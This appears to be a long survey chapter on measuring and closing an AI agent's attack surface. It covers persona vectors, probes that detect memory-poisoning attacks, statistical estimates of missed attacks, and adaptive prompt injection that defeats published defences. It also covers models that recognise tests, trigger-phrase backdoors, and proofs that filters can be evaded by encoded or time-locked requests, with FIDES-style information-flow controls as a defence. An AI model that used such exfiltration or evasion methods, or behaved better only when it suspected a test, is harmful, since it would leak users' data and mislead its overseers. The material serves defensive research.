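In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) studied 53 traits in two open models. They could not compute a vector for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the evil examples needed for the subtraction. They then computed the vector in a fine-tuned variant, and it worked when they added it to the original model. The original therefore already had the direction, but the standard method had missed it. The method also failed for four other general traits in gpt-oss-20b, but for none in Qwen3-8B. A list made for one model may therefore have different gaps from a list made for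 another.

A short list of directions can still look nearly complete. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models, including Llama-3.3-70B, play 275 roles. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles, but that figure covers only roles the team had thought of. In ordinary conversations, the persona directions accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the replies, which is plausible, but nobody has shown that it contains nothing harmful. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) acknowledges that its prompts do not cover every trait, language or subject.

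In a model with 5,120 activations per token, any 5,120 independent directions are enough to describe every possible shift, so a list of them is provably complete. The list is useless, though, because it does not distinguish a shift toward carelessness from one toward writing in French.

A list of meaningful directions is complete only if every harmful shift has a noticeable projection onto at least one of them. Proving this would require a definition of "harmful shift" that does not depend on the list, and none of these studies offers one. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) draws on an argument that, if a model represents the odds of a concept in a certain way, all directions that make the concept more likely are parallel. The list would then need only one direction per concept, but someone would still have to list the concepts.

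The entries are also not fully reliable. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that a vector that works on some inputs can fail or even have the opposite effect on others. Zeng and colleagues also cite a proof that steering vectors are not identifiable, meaning that the model's observed behaviour does not determine a single correct vector.

Some dispositions appear only under certain conditions. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to behave badly after a trigger phrase. Without the phrase, the models behaved almost normally, so a developer testing with ordinary prompts could easily have missed the problem. The researchers also found that prompts that matched a trained character could bring out that character without asking for anything unsafe.

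Removing a direction may not be enough to prevent misbehaviour either. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a small group of directions in a 14-billion-parameter model that later carried broad misbehaviour. Blocking these directions throughout training on bad advice reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data. Editing the weights afterwards did not work. In the clearest case, the misbehaviour returned, and about 97% of the activation pattern behind it had re-formed inside the region the edit had cleared.

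### Probes as a partial check

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts a property of the text. Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes to separate ordinary documents from documents containing an attack on the assistant's memory. They report their results as AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen attack document a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

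Within each of six models, the best single-layer probes scored between 0.93 and 0.99. As few as 125 training documents were enough to score above 0.95. This is strong evidence that the attacks leave a recognisable trace inside each model.

A probe trained on one model performed near chance on another, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.54, when the team only reduced both models' activations to a shared set of main directions. After the team rotated one model's activations to line up with the other's, the probe reached 0.74 to 0.85, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 for probes trained directly on the second model. The trace is therefore partly shared between models, but a developer who changes the model has to realign or retrain the probe and then test it again.

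A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose the mail assistant reads 10,000 documents, of which ten contain an attack, and the probe catches nine of the ten while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. The probe then raises about 500 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is real.

These probes detect hostile documents when the assistant reads them, before it saves anything, which is also a different task from detecting tool drift. If the user mentions in conversation that they hate queues, there is no attack to detect, and a perfect probe would correctly flag nothing.

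To detect tool drift, the developer needs to take a measurement at the moment the model sets a parameter. With access to the activations, they could compute a direction for each important trade-off, such as quick against thorough, and measure how far each saved note shifts the activations along it. They could then run the task with and without each note, starting with the notes that cause the largest shifts. This could make the 3,000 pairs manageable, and it might reveal a shift that was slightly too small to change the setting in one test but would change it in another. Nobody seems to have measured how many harmful pairs this screen would miss, so a small shift doesn't show that a note is safe.

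Watching even one direction can help. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position along the line between its usual assistant character and other roles predicted when it would start to behave strangely. Keeping activations within a normal range along that line reduced harmful replies without making the models less capable.

Vendors of closed models can run these checks, but their customers don't have access to the activations the checks require. A customer who wants to know whether a note about queues affects the scan setting has to run the same request several times with the note and several times without it, and repeat the comparison when the vendor updates the model.

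## Estimating what the list has missed

Code searches, taxonomies, hazard studies and memory tests all make a list longer, but they don't show how much is still missing. Ecologists rarely see every species in a forest or every fish in a lake, so they estimate how many they missed from patterns in what they catch. Software testers have borrowed some of these methods, and a developer can apply them to an agent's attack surface.

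### Two lists and their overlap

To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. If a quarter of the next catch carries a mark, the first catch probably contained about a quarter of all the fish. This method, capture-recapture, also works on lists. Suppose one search finds $a$ items, another finds $b$, and $m$ items appear on both lists. The share of the second list that the first search also found, $m/b$, is an estimate of the first search's recall. The estimated total is therefore

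$$\hat N = \frac{a}{m/b} = \frac{ab}{m}.$$

For small counts, statisticians prefer Chapman's version, $(a+1)(b+1)/(m+1) - 1$. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that applied it to two lists of links extracted from the same set of citations.

The formula assumes that the real items stay the same between the two searches, that whoever compares the lists can tell which entries match, and that the searches are independent. Independence means that an item on the first list is no more likely than any other item to be on the second.

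In a hypothetical example, two engineers each list a coding agent's sources of text. The first reads the code and finds 24. The second records the requests that the harness sends to the model, traces each passage back to its origin and finds 20. Sixteen sources appear on both lists. The table compares this example with the two harnesses for which Li, Cui and colleagues had both a manual list and one from their tool, CORA.

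| Agent | First list | Second list | Shared | Estimated total | Estimated missing from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented coding agent | 24 | 20 | 16 | 30 | 2 |
| Codex | 30 | 28 | 28 | 30 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 42 | 38 | 38 | 42 | 0 |

The two engineers have found 28 different sources between them, so the estimate suggests that two more exist. Allowing for chance, the total could be anything from 28 to about 33.

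Whenever every item on the second list is also on the first, $m$ equals $b$ and the formula returns $a$, so it estimates that nothing is missing. This happened for Codex and Gemini CLI. If CORA had found only three Codex sources, all on the manual list, the estimate would still have been 30.

CORA's agreement with the manual list is stronger evidence of completeness because CORA found 28 sources rather than three. If the manual list had contained only 90% of Codex's sources, an independent search that found 28 would have had about a 5% chance of finding none that the list lacked ($0.9^{28} \approx 0.05$). So even if the searches were independent, Codex could still have 33 sources instead of 30. A similar calculation allows about three extra sources for Gemini CLI.

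Li, Cui and colleagues made both lists by reading the same code, so the searches were not independent. Suppose a harness has 40 sources, 20 obvious and 20 obscure, and each search has a 90% chance of finding each obvious source and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each search finds 20 sources, and 16.4 sources appear on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 24 instead of 40.

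*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) reports that the method fails in software inspection when the lists are dependent, and that the assumption needed to determine the total cannot be tested from the data. Comparing two lists gives three counts (items only on the first, only on the second, and on both), and estimating the three unknowns (the total and the recall of each search) uses all of them, which leaves no information for checking whether the lists are independent.

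More lists help because they allow models in which some items are harder to find than others. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes four types of model, based on whether bugs differ in how easy they are to find and whether testers differ in skill. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates.

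Four people reading the same code would all miss what the code doesn't show, so it is better for each search to use different evidence. For an agent, one list could come from the code, one from recorded requests, one from questioning the agent, and one from the vendor.

If two searches specialise in different classes of vulnerability, their lists will share very little and the estimated total will be too high. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) points out that bug bounty programmes, hired testers and a company's own engineers each tend to find certain classes.

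Poor matching has the same effect. If the two engineers use different names for four of their shared sources and don't notice, $m$ drops from 16 to 12 and the estimate rises from 30 to 40. Tetteh and colleagues had this problem when different models gave the same controllers different names.

Language models make it easy to produce several lists, but the lists may all contain only the same obvious items. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) gave models files with known numbers of vulnerabilities. In files with nine, the models typically found only three or four. If two models report the same four, capture-recapture estimates a total of four instead of nine. The models in that test are now old, but anyone using newer ones should check for the same problem.

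One way to check is to plant a known number of items. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* describes how Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture on four requirements documents, each containing 15 to 29 known defects that they had put back in. A developer could similarly add ten harmless sources to a copy of the harness and count how many each search finds. This measures recall directly, but only for the kinds of source the developer thought to plant.

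### Sampling what a scan passed over

A developer who has only one search can test a random sample of the items the search did not select. Dabas and colleagues did this for tool drift, in which a user's personal preferences change an agent's settings in unrelated tasks.

The team took the definitions of 6,062 tools from Smithery, a public registry of tools for agents. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, scored each definition from 1 to 5 for how easily such preferences could change the tool's settings for the worse. The team flagged the 608 tools that scored 4 or 5, then tested 50 randomly chosen flagged tools and 50 unflagged ones with GPT-5.2.

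One of the flagged tools creates projects on GitLab, a site where programmers store code. The user asked the agent to set up a project for software that handles patient data. The agent made the project private when it had no memories about the user, but made it public when it had memories that he never locks his front door and rarely adjusts privacy settings.

The tests induced drift in 42 of the 50 flagged tools and 3 of the 50 unflagged ones. At 84% against 6%, the scanner clearly separates the two groups. But the unflagged group is nine times as large, so even a low rate there adds up to many missed tools. The following estimate is a new calculation from these counts, not a result from the paper:

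$$608 \times \frac{42}{50} \approx 511, \qquad 5{,}454 \times \frac{3}{50} \approx 327, \qquad \text{recall} \approx \frac{511}{511 + 327} \approx 61\%.$$

So the scanner probably missed about four in ten of the susceptible tools. This figure is very uncertain because it depends on just three positive tests. An exact 95% confidence interval for the rate among unflagged tools runs from 1.25% to 16.55%, which gives a wide range for recall:

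| Assumed rate among unflagged tools | Susceptible tools missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 68 | 88% |
| 6% (as measured) | 327 | 61% |
| 16.55% | 903 | 36% |

The table uses a fixed value of 511 for the number of susceptible flagged tools. That number is uncertain too, but it matters less. Testing more unflagged tools is the best way to narrow the range. If the team had tested 500 and found drift in 30, the rate would still be 6%, but recall would lie between roughly 52% and 70%.

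The estimate also depends on how well the tests work. For each tool, Dabas and colleagues wrote memories that targeted the tendency the scanner had identified, such as comfort with risk. The scanner identifies no weak point for a tool that scores 1 or 2, so the tests of unflagged tools may have been less well aimed. If they were, the true recall is below 61%. Another model might also drift on more of both the flagged and unflagged tools, since most other models in the main benchmark drifted more than GPT-5.2.

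The scanner could miss some settings because of its design. It covers only settings with a fixed set of named values, such as "private" and "public", and excludes numbers and free text. It would therefore miss a time limit that the agent might shorten because of an impatient user's memories. The paper's description also excludes yes-or-no settings, but the scanner's prompt uses a switch for making backups as an example that deserves a high score, so it is unclear how consistently the scanner covered such switches.

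This method needs a complete set of items to sample from. The registry provides one for its own tools, but the estimate doesn't cover tools outside it. A developer looking for context sources could use the functions in the harness's code as the set. Suppose the code has 400 functions, and a scan picks out 20 that load text into the context. The developer could choose 50 of the other 380 at random and have somebody read them closely.

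### How often something new turns up

A long series of tests can also help estimate how much remains undiscovered, because discoveries usually become rarer as fewer things remain to be found. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this idea to fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see what breaks. It treated each input as an animal and the input's path through the program as the animal's species.

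The Good-Turing estimator gives the chance that the next input will reveal a new species. If $n$ is the number of inputs so far, and $f_1$ is the number of species that have appeared exactly once, then

$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Suppose one of the $n$ inputs had come last. It would have revealed a new path only if no other input had taken that path. This is true of the $f_1$ inputs whose paths were seen exactly once, so the next input should have about an $f_1/n$ chance of revealing a new path.

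Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on a program that reads image files:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen exactly twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input finds a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Expected wait for a new path | about 1.5 minutes | about 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new path | about 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

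A tester who looked only at the last row would have made the wrong decision both times, stopping after 12 hours and continuing after 24. When a vendor says its testers have found nothing new for a week, a buyer should also ask for the counts behind the Good-Turing estimate.

A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many species remain unseen. For large samples the estimate is about $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_2$ is the number of species seen exactly twice. After 24 hours this gave $95^2/84$, or about 107 paths. The fuzzer had found about 5,100 paths by then, so Böhme's display showed the search as 98% complete. But over the next six days the fuzzer found about 300 more, nearly three times the estimate.

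One likely reason is that this fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that worked, so its inputs are not independent draws. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) reports that Böhme and colleagues later showed that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk in this kind of fuzzing. Such estimates are hard to check because nobody knows the true total for a large program, so Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues planned to test 12 estimators on artificial programs with known totals (*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, 2025).

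For attacks on agents, the tester also has to decide what counts as a species. In the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, 271,588 attempts produced 8,648 successes after exact duplicates were removed. If each of these successes is its own species, each has appeared once, and the Good-Turing estimate is 3.2%. The organisers also sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. If each strategy is a species, nearly all have presumably appeared many times, and the estimate is close to zero. Because the estimate depends on this choice, a claim that testing has stopped finding new kinds of attack means little without a definition of "kind".

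The estimate changes during testing, so a tester who checks it every day and stops when it looks good will stop too early more often than the stated error rate allows. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this with an upper bound that remains valid whenever the tester stops.

They tried it on about 5,000 recorded sessions in which people used coding agents, with the failures sorted into 538 kinds. On average, they had to draw about 3,000 sessions at random before the bound fell below 10%. At that point, a developer could be confident only that the next session had less than a one-in-ten chance of revealing a new kind of failure. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand would take far more sessions.

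Li, Hays and colleagues note that the method does not account for how severe a failure is. A failure too rare to appear in testing could still do enormous damage. Their bound also requires test tasks that match real use, or differ from it in a known way. A developer may be able to meet this requirement for ordinary tasks by sampling past requests, but no developer has a representative sample of future attacks.

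### When nothing new turns up

If no species has appeared exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is zero, which is too optimistic after a short test. The rule of three gives a more cautious answer. Suppose each attempt has a chance $p$ of revealing something new. The chance that $n$ independent attempts reveal nothing new is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

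After 300 attempts without a new find, a tester can be 95% confident that $p$ is at most about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.01% would take 30,000 attempts without a new find. The tester has to set the number of attempts in advance, because a long series of tests will often contain a stretch without new finds by chance.

The rule also applies to the 50 functions that somebody read closely. If none of them loads text into the context, up to 6% of the 380 functions that the scan passed over, or about 23, could still do so. That is more than the harness's 20 known sources, so reading all 380 would probably be worth the time.

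An upper limit on $p$ does not limit the number of undiscovered attacks. A 1% chance could come from one attack that works fairly often or from a thousand that each work very rarely. An attacker who finds any of them can then use it every time.

### Attackers who do not resemble the sample

Estimates based on past attacks assume that future attacks will use the same mix of methods, but attackers study defences and change their methods to get past them.

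In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its own rules). Most of the papers proposing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated searches and a contest with over 500 people, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

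Two of the defences let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard, fixed test set. An automated search adapted to those defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. If a developer had run 300 fixed attacks with no successes, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 1% on the success rate, but that limit would have applied only to attacks drawn from the fixed set.

Other tests of defences have had similar results. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a study whose attacks got past all eight defences it tested. The paper's own adaptive attackers can query a defended agent for up to ten rounds. A coverage claim should therefore include whether the testers knew about the defence and how many attempts they could make.

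An agent can also have a large exposed surface even if few attempts succeed. In the contest by Dziemian and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5%, but contestants succeeded against it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that success rates approached 100% for most models within ten queries on a benchmark drawn from the earlier and larger contest. Both contests used models that now have successors, so these rates don't describe current agents, but any attacker who can try repeatedly has the same advantage.

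Attempts in a contest are not independent draws either. Dziemian and colleagues found one template that worked, with small changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One contestant submitted all 63 of the successful attempts that used it. If this person had not entered, the organisers might not have seen the template, even with hundreds of thousands of attempts from everyone else. The effective sample size is therefore closer to the number of inventive attackers than to the number of attempts.

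A tester could estimate what the list has missed by counting how many successful methods came from only one contestant. If many did, the next skilled person will probably find another. This count is a better guide to what remains than the number of attempts, but it doesn't account for attackers with more time, money or computing power than the contestants.

Results from weaker models are also a poor guide to stronger ones. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on other models, those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model, never succeeded on Opus. A tester who collects attacks only on a weaker model could see them all fail against a stronger one and still know very little about attacks designed for the stronger model.

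### Tests that the model recognises

The agent can distort the sample too, if it behaves differently when it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude Opus. When the testers asked afterwards, version 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and version 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of runs in which the model mentioned unprompted that it was being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who searches transcripts for such remarks could conclude that awareness had fallen, even though the model had become better at recognising tests.

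Suppose the mail assistant resists 300 test attacks, but recognises 200 of them as tests and is unusually careful in those. Only the other 100 show how it would behave in real use, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% instead of 1%. If the developer can't tell which 100 those are, the corrected limit is a guess.

Researchers disagree about how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. In some experiments, models that reasoned about being tested refused more harmful requests or took fewer covert actions. The effect may also depend on what the model thinks the test is for. In an example from *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), a model considers that the user might be testing whether it follows instructions. This could make it more willing to comply, and the test results could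 then be too pessimistic.

A model's awareness that it is being tested affects only tests of its behavior. If an engineer plants a random string in a file and checks whether it appears in the request that the harness sends, the model's awareness doesn't change the result. Awareness can therefore bias estimates of how many attacks work, but not estimates of how many context sources a list has missed.

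### Why publish an estimate at all

One could argue that an estimate with this many assumptions is worse than none, because readers sometimes remember the number and forget the conditions. A vendor could easily report "30 found, 30 estimated" as "100% complete".

Still, if a list comes without an estimate of what it missed, many readers will assume it is complete. If Dabas and colleagues had published only the 608 flagged tools, a developer might have assumed that the other 5,454 were safe. Because they also tested 50 of the unflagged tools, readers can calculate that several hundred of the 5,454 are probably susceptible too, though the number could be as low as 68 or as high as 903.

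Later finds can also show how far off an estimate was. Böhme's 24-hour figures implied about 107 unseen paths, and the next six days showed that this was too low. A list with no estimate gives no number to compare later finds with.

Shared blind spots, obscure items, unimaginative attackers and a model that behaves better in tests than in use all make the estimate of what is missing too low. Poor matching and overly specialised searches make it too high, but a careful analyst can check for both. A high estimate is therefore usually a good reason to keep searching. When the estimate is zero, as it was for Codex, the developer should find out whether the two searches could have overlooked the same things before treating the list as finished.

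## Restricting the agent so that the list can be closed

An estimate of how many attacks a list has missed can fail as soon as somebody invents a new kind of attack. Since nobody can list every hostile text, a developer may do better to change the agent so that it matters less which texts it receives. Many products instead rely on filters, which have proven limits.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

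The broadest limit is Rice's theorem, from 1953. It concerns what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, which group the program belongs to. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, state the theorem for Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. Write $\langle M\rangle$ for the text of a program $M$, $L(M)$ for the set of inputs it accepts, and $\mathbb{P}$ for the permitted behaviours. Then no algorithm can decide membership of

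$$\{\langle M\rangle : L(M)\in\mathbb{P}\},$$

unless $\mathbb{P}$ is empty or contains every behaviour a program can have.

No checker can always determine whether a program will ever mail the user's address book to a stranger. Suppose such a checker existed. For any program $Q$, one could write a new program that first runs $Q$ without access to mail and then mails the address book to a stranger. The new program would mail the address book exactly when $Q$ finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

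This does not make it impossible to secure an agent. A real agent has a limited context and a limited disk, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem "does not technically apply" to such systems. Somebody could in principle check a finite agent by trying every input, but even a short email has too many possible contents to try them all.

The theorem also allows proofs about particular programs, such as the seL4 kernel, and a cautious checker that rejects any program it cannot prove harmless. Most importantly, it concerns a checker that must handle any program it is given. The mail assistant's developer writes the harness, so they can design it to make the important questions easy to answer.

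### Filters that read the text

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a result that does apply to texts of limited length, about filters that read a model's output and block forbidden meanings. They assume that the model can apply any reversible code it is told to use, that the recipient may know how to reverse the code, and that a forbidden text remains forbidden in coded form. Under these assumptions, the filter must block everything or nothing.

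For example, some code swaps the harmless text "See you on Tuesday" with a forbidden text that contains the user's account number. A model using that code to send the forbidden text would output "See you on Tuesday", and the recipient would decode it to recover the account number. The filter has no information about which codes the recipient has, so it must block the harmless text too and, by the same argument, every other text.

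The result assumes that a filter must be certain, so any text that might be a disguise counts as forbidden. It does not rule out a filter that is allowed some mistakes, and its strict version covers only filters that see the output alone. Glukhov and colleagues note that the models of 2023 could not reliably apply complicated codes, although models with a code interpreter might.

An agent with only two permitted outputs can still leak a secret. Suppose the mail assistant may fetch only two harmless pages, both on a site that the attacker can watch. A hostile instruction could make it fetch one page for each 0 in the secret's binary form and the other for each 1. A 16-digit account number would take 54 requests, because $2^{54}$ is the first power of 2 above $10^{16}$.

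Filtering what goes in has its own limit. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. Their attacker encrypts a harmful request and hides it in the apparently random word choices of an ordinary prompt. The key is the solution to a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick to set but slow to solve:

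$$f(n,r) = r^{(2^t)} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq.$$

The only known way to solve the puzzle without the primes $p$ and $q$ is to square $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times in a row. For $n=33$, $r=2$ and $t=10$, ten squarings modulo 33 give 16. Someone who knows that $33 = 3\times 11$ can instead reduce the exponent $2^{10}$ modulo $(3-1)(11-1)=20$ to get 4, then compute $2^4 = 16$. When $n$ and $t are large, the attacker can use this shortcut to set the puzzle with little computation. The model has time to solve it, but a filter that must finish sooner than the model does not.

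The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, and that the filter is much faster than the model and cannot inspect its weights. Ball and colleagues also constructed the model to decode hidden requests, so the theorem does not show that any model now on sale behaves this way. They admit that the model is contrived, but reply that contrived attacks in cryptography have later become real.

Ball and colleagues' second theorem covers the filtering of outputs, and it holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model. In the theorem, harm is a fact about the world that neither can look up. They point out that if harm were easy to recognise, a filter would be trivial to build.

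They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. That seems right for harm in general, but not for harms that a program can check for. For example, a short program can check whether an email's recipient is one the user named, even though nobody can write a program that decides whether the email is harmful.

Glukhov and colleagues suggest restricting the agent with access control and pre-approved templates. An assistant's summary of an email might have to follow a template such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [date]". Somebody can vet every template in advance, but an email that fits none of them gets no useful summary.

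### One checkpoint for every action

Designers can limit what any content can cause instead of listing all harmful content. This requires complete mediation, which means that every action the agent requests must go through a monitor that allows or refuses it. The monitor can then limit the agent's capabilities (its permissions to use particular tools).

Reviewing tools before installation cannot replace checking what the agent does with them. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill whose code always sends whatever body the model writes. Two versions have identical code, but one comes with instructions to use a fixed template and the other with instructions to copy a password into the body. A reviewer who has the same evidence for both versions cannot safely exempt either from later checks. The monitor can inspect the actual message when the agent is about to send it.

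*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves what such a monitor can achieve. Suppose an agent looks up the user's account number and then summarises an email containing an instruction to fetch a web address that contains the number. If the monitor withdraws the fetch tool as soon as the agent reads the email, the model can still attempt the request, but the attempt has no effect. Dongol calls this withdrawal a fence.

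The standard for success is a reference agent with the same plan and monitor, and a model that never obeys instructions in untrusted text. Let $D$ be the set of pairs of secrets that an attacker can tell apart by watching an agent. The real agent is "relatively secure" if

$$D(\text{real agent}) \subseteq D(\text{reference agent}).$$

This allows disclosures that are part of the task. If a calendar assistant shares the user's availability with anyone who asks for a meeting, an injected instruction that obtains the same information doesn't add a leak, but one that obtains a password reset code does.

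Dongol points out a weakness in the definition. Suppose the reference agent reveals to an attacker only whether a guess at a secret is right, while an injection makes the real agent send the whole secret. For any two secrets, some guess would distinguish them, so the real agent still counts as relatively secure. Dongol also gives a stricter definition that excludes this case.

By the fence theorem, every plan is relatively secure if, at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. A computer has checked the proof. The theorem assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the moments when the model obeys do not depend on the secrets. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. For a run that may never end, the model must also not obey injections forever.

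The mail assistant as described so far is outside the theorem's scope, because its model chooses every step as it goes. The developer would have to rebuild it so that a planner fixes the steps from the user's request before the assistant reads any mail. The proof also relies on seven assumptions about the running system, and the assistant could break each of them:

| Assumption | How the mail assistant could break it |
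|---|---|
| A trusted program carries out the plan | The model skips or changes a step |
| Every tool call and untrusted read goes through the monitor | The assistant also has a browser that the monitor does not control |
| Untrusted text enters the context only after the monitor allows the read | The harness loads the newest subject lines at startup |
| A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see | Refusals appear in a public log |
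| The attacker cannot see the agent's internal steps | Displaying an answer loads an image from the attacker's server |
| A new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted text | The memory file brings back a note based on a web page |
| The attacker cannot write to trusted sources | The harness trusts a calendar that accepts strangers' invitations |

A fence would severely limit this assistant, which could no longer reply to an email after reading it. Requiring approval is less restrictive, but the wording of the approval matters. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves a reply, and the approval permits the next email whatever it says. An injected request causes an email containing private data to be sent first, which uses up the approval, and the monitor then refuses the real reply. The assistant's approval prompt should therefore cover one exact recipient and text. Even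 then, the timing of the reply can reveal whether the private data matched the approved text.

### Labels that follow the text

Information flow control is less drastic than a fence because it restricts how the agent can use each piece of data instead of removing whole tools. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to everything the agent handles. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything derived even partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Ann and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

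The monitor checks these labels before each tool call. One rule allows a consequential action only if trusted data led to it, and another allows a message only if every recipient may read its contents.

In an ordinary agent, these rules would block much useful work. Once an email enters the context, everything the model writes is untrusted, including a reply the user asked for. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name.

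Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to summarise a supplier's price list and send the summary to Dana in accounts, and the request gives both addresses. With FIDES, the task would run like this:

1. The harness labels the request as trusted, and the main model asks for the page.
2. The harness stores the page in a variable labelled "untrusted".
3. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable. The harness stores the summary in another untrusted variable.
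4. The main model requests an email to Dana with the summary as its body. The monitor checks that both the decision to send and the recipient are trusted, and then sends the email.

Text from the web page can appear in the body of the message but cannot determine its recipient. If the page contains an instruction to write to somebody else, that instruction can at most end up in the summary. False bank details on the page could still reach Dana, because the rule allows untrusted text in the body.

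### The claim that becomes provable

The developer can now make a claim about every possible web page without listing any. Fix the user's request $q$ and the random numbers the model uses. Let $u$ be the text of the page and $\mathrm{to}(q,u)$ the recipients of all the emails the assistant sends. Then

$$\mathrm{to}(q,u) = \mathrm{to}(q,u') \quad \text{for all texts } u \text{ and } u'.$$

The main model's context contains the request, the tool descriptions and the names of variables, none of which depends on the page. The model therefore makes the same tool calls in both cases, and only the contents of the body can differ.

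Some tasks need the main model to learn something from untrusted text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES lets the second model answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. If the main model sees $k$ yes-or-no answers, it can follow at most $2^k$ plans for a given request and set of random numbers. With three answers, a reviewer would have at most eight plans to read and could complete the list of paths, which was hopeless when any text could lead to any call.

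The claim holds only if the monitor covers every way of sending data, the harness labels everything correctly, and the mail tool uses the address it receives. Delivery errors need labels too, because outsiders can write them. If the user pastes a stranger's text into the request, the harness will treat it as trusted.

Keeping secrets is harder than protecting the recipient. Costa and colleagues prove only "explicit secrecy", which prevents the agent from copying secret data directly into a public place. An attacker who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn something from its choices, as with the 54 page requests. A stronger property, noninterference, would mean nothing the attacker sees depends on the secret. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive because the agent could hardly use any tool with public effects after reading private data.

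"Completeness" can also have a different meaning in formal work on AI security. A system is $p$-complete if, with nobody attacking it, its answers are acceptable with probability at least $p$. Some researchers then define security as a game, as cryptographers do. An adversary may choose the prompt and the context, and in some versions may also see the model or tamper with its training data. The adversary wins if the answer is unacceptable. The adversary's advantage is the probability of winning minus $1-p$, the failure rate allowed without an attack. If a system is 95% complete and an adversary wins 12% of the time, the advantage is 7 percentage points. Proving that a system is complete in this sense does not show that its attack surface has been fully listed.

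### Security bought with unfinished tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, which cover four simulated settings. A basic agent without label checks allowed 152 successful attacks, and FIDES without the checks allowed 21. No attack succeeded against either agent with the checks on.

The zero is less surprising than it looks because the team used the benchmark's own attacks to choose the labels, marking a data field as untrusted if at least one attack used it. The test shows that the monitor enforces its labels, but not whether a developer without a list of the attacks would label the right fields.

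The checks also stopped the agents from completing many ordinary tasks. The table gives the percentage completed when nobody was attacking:

| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
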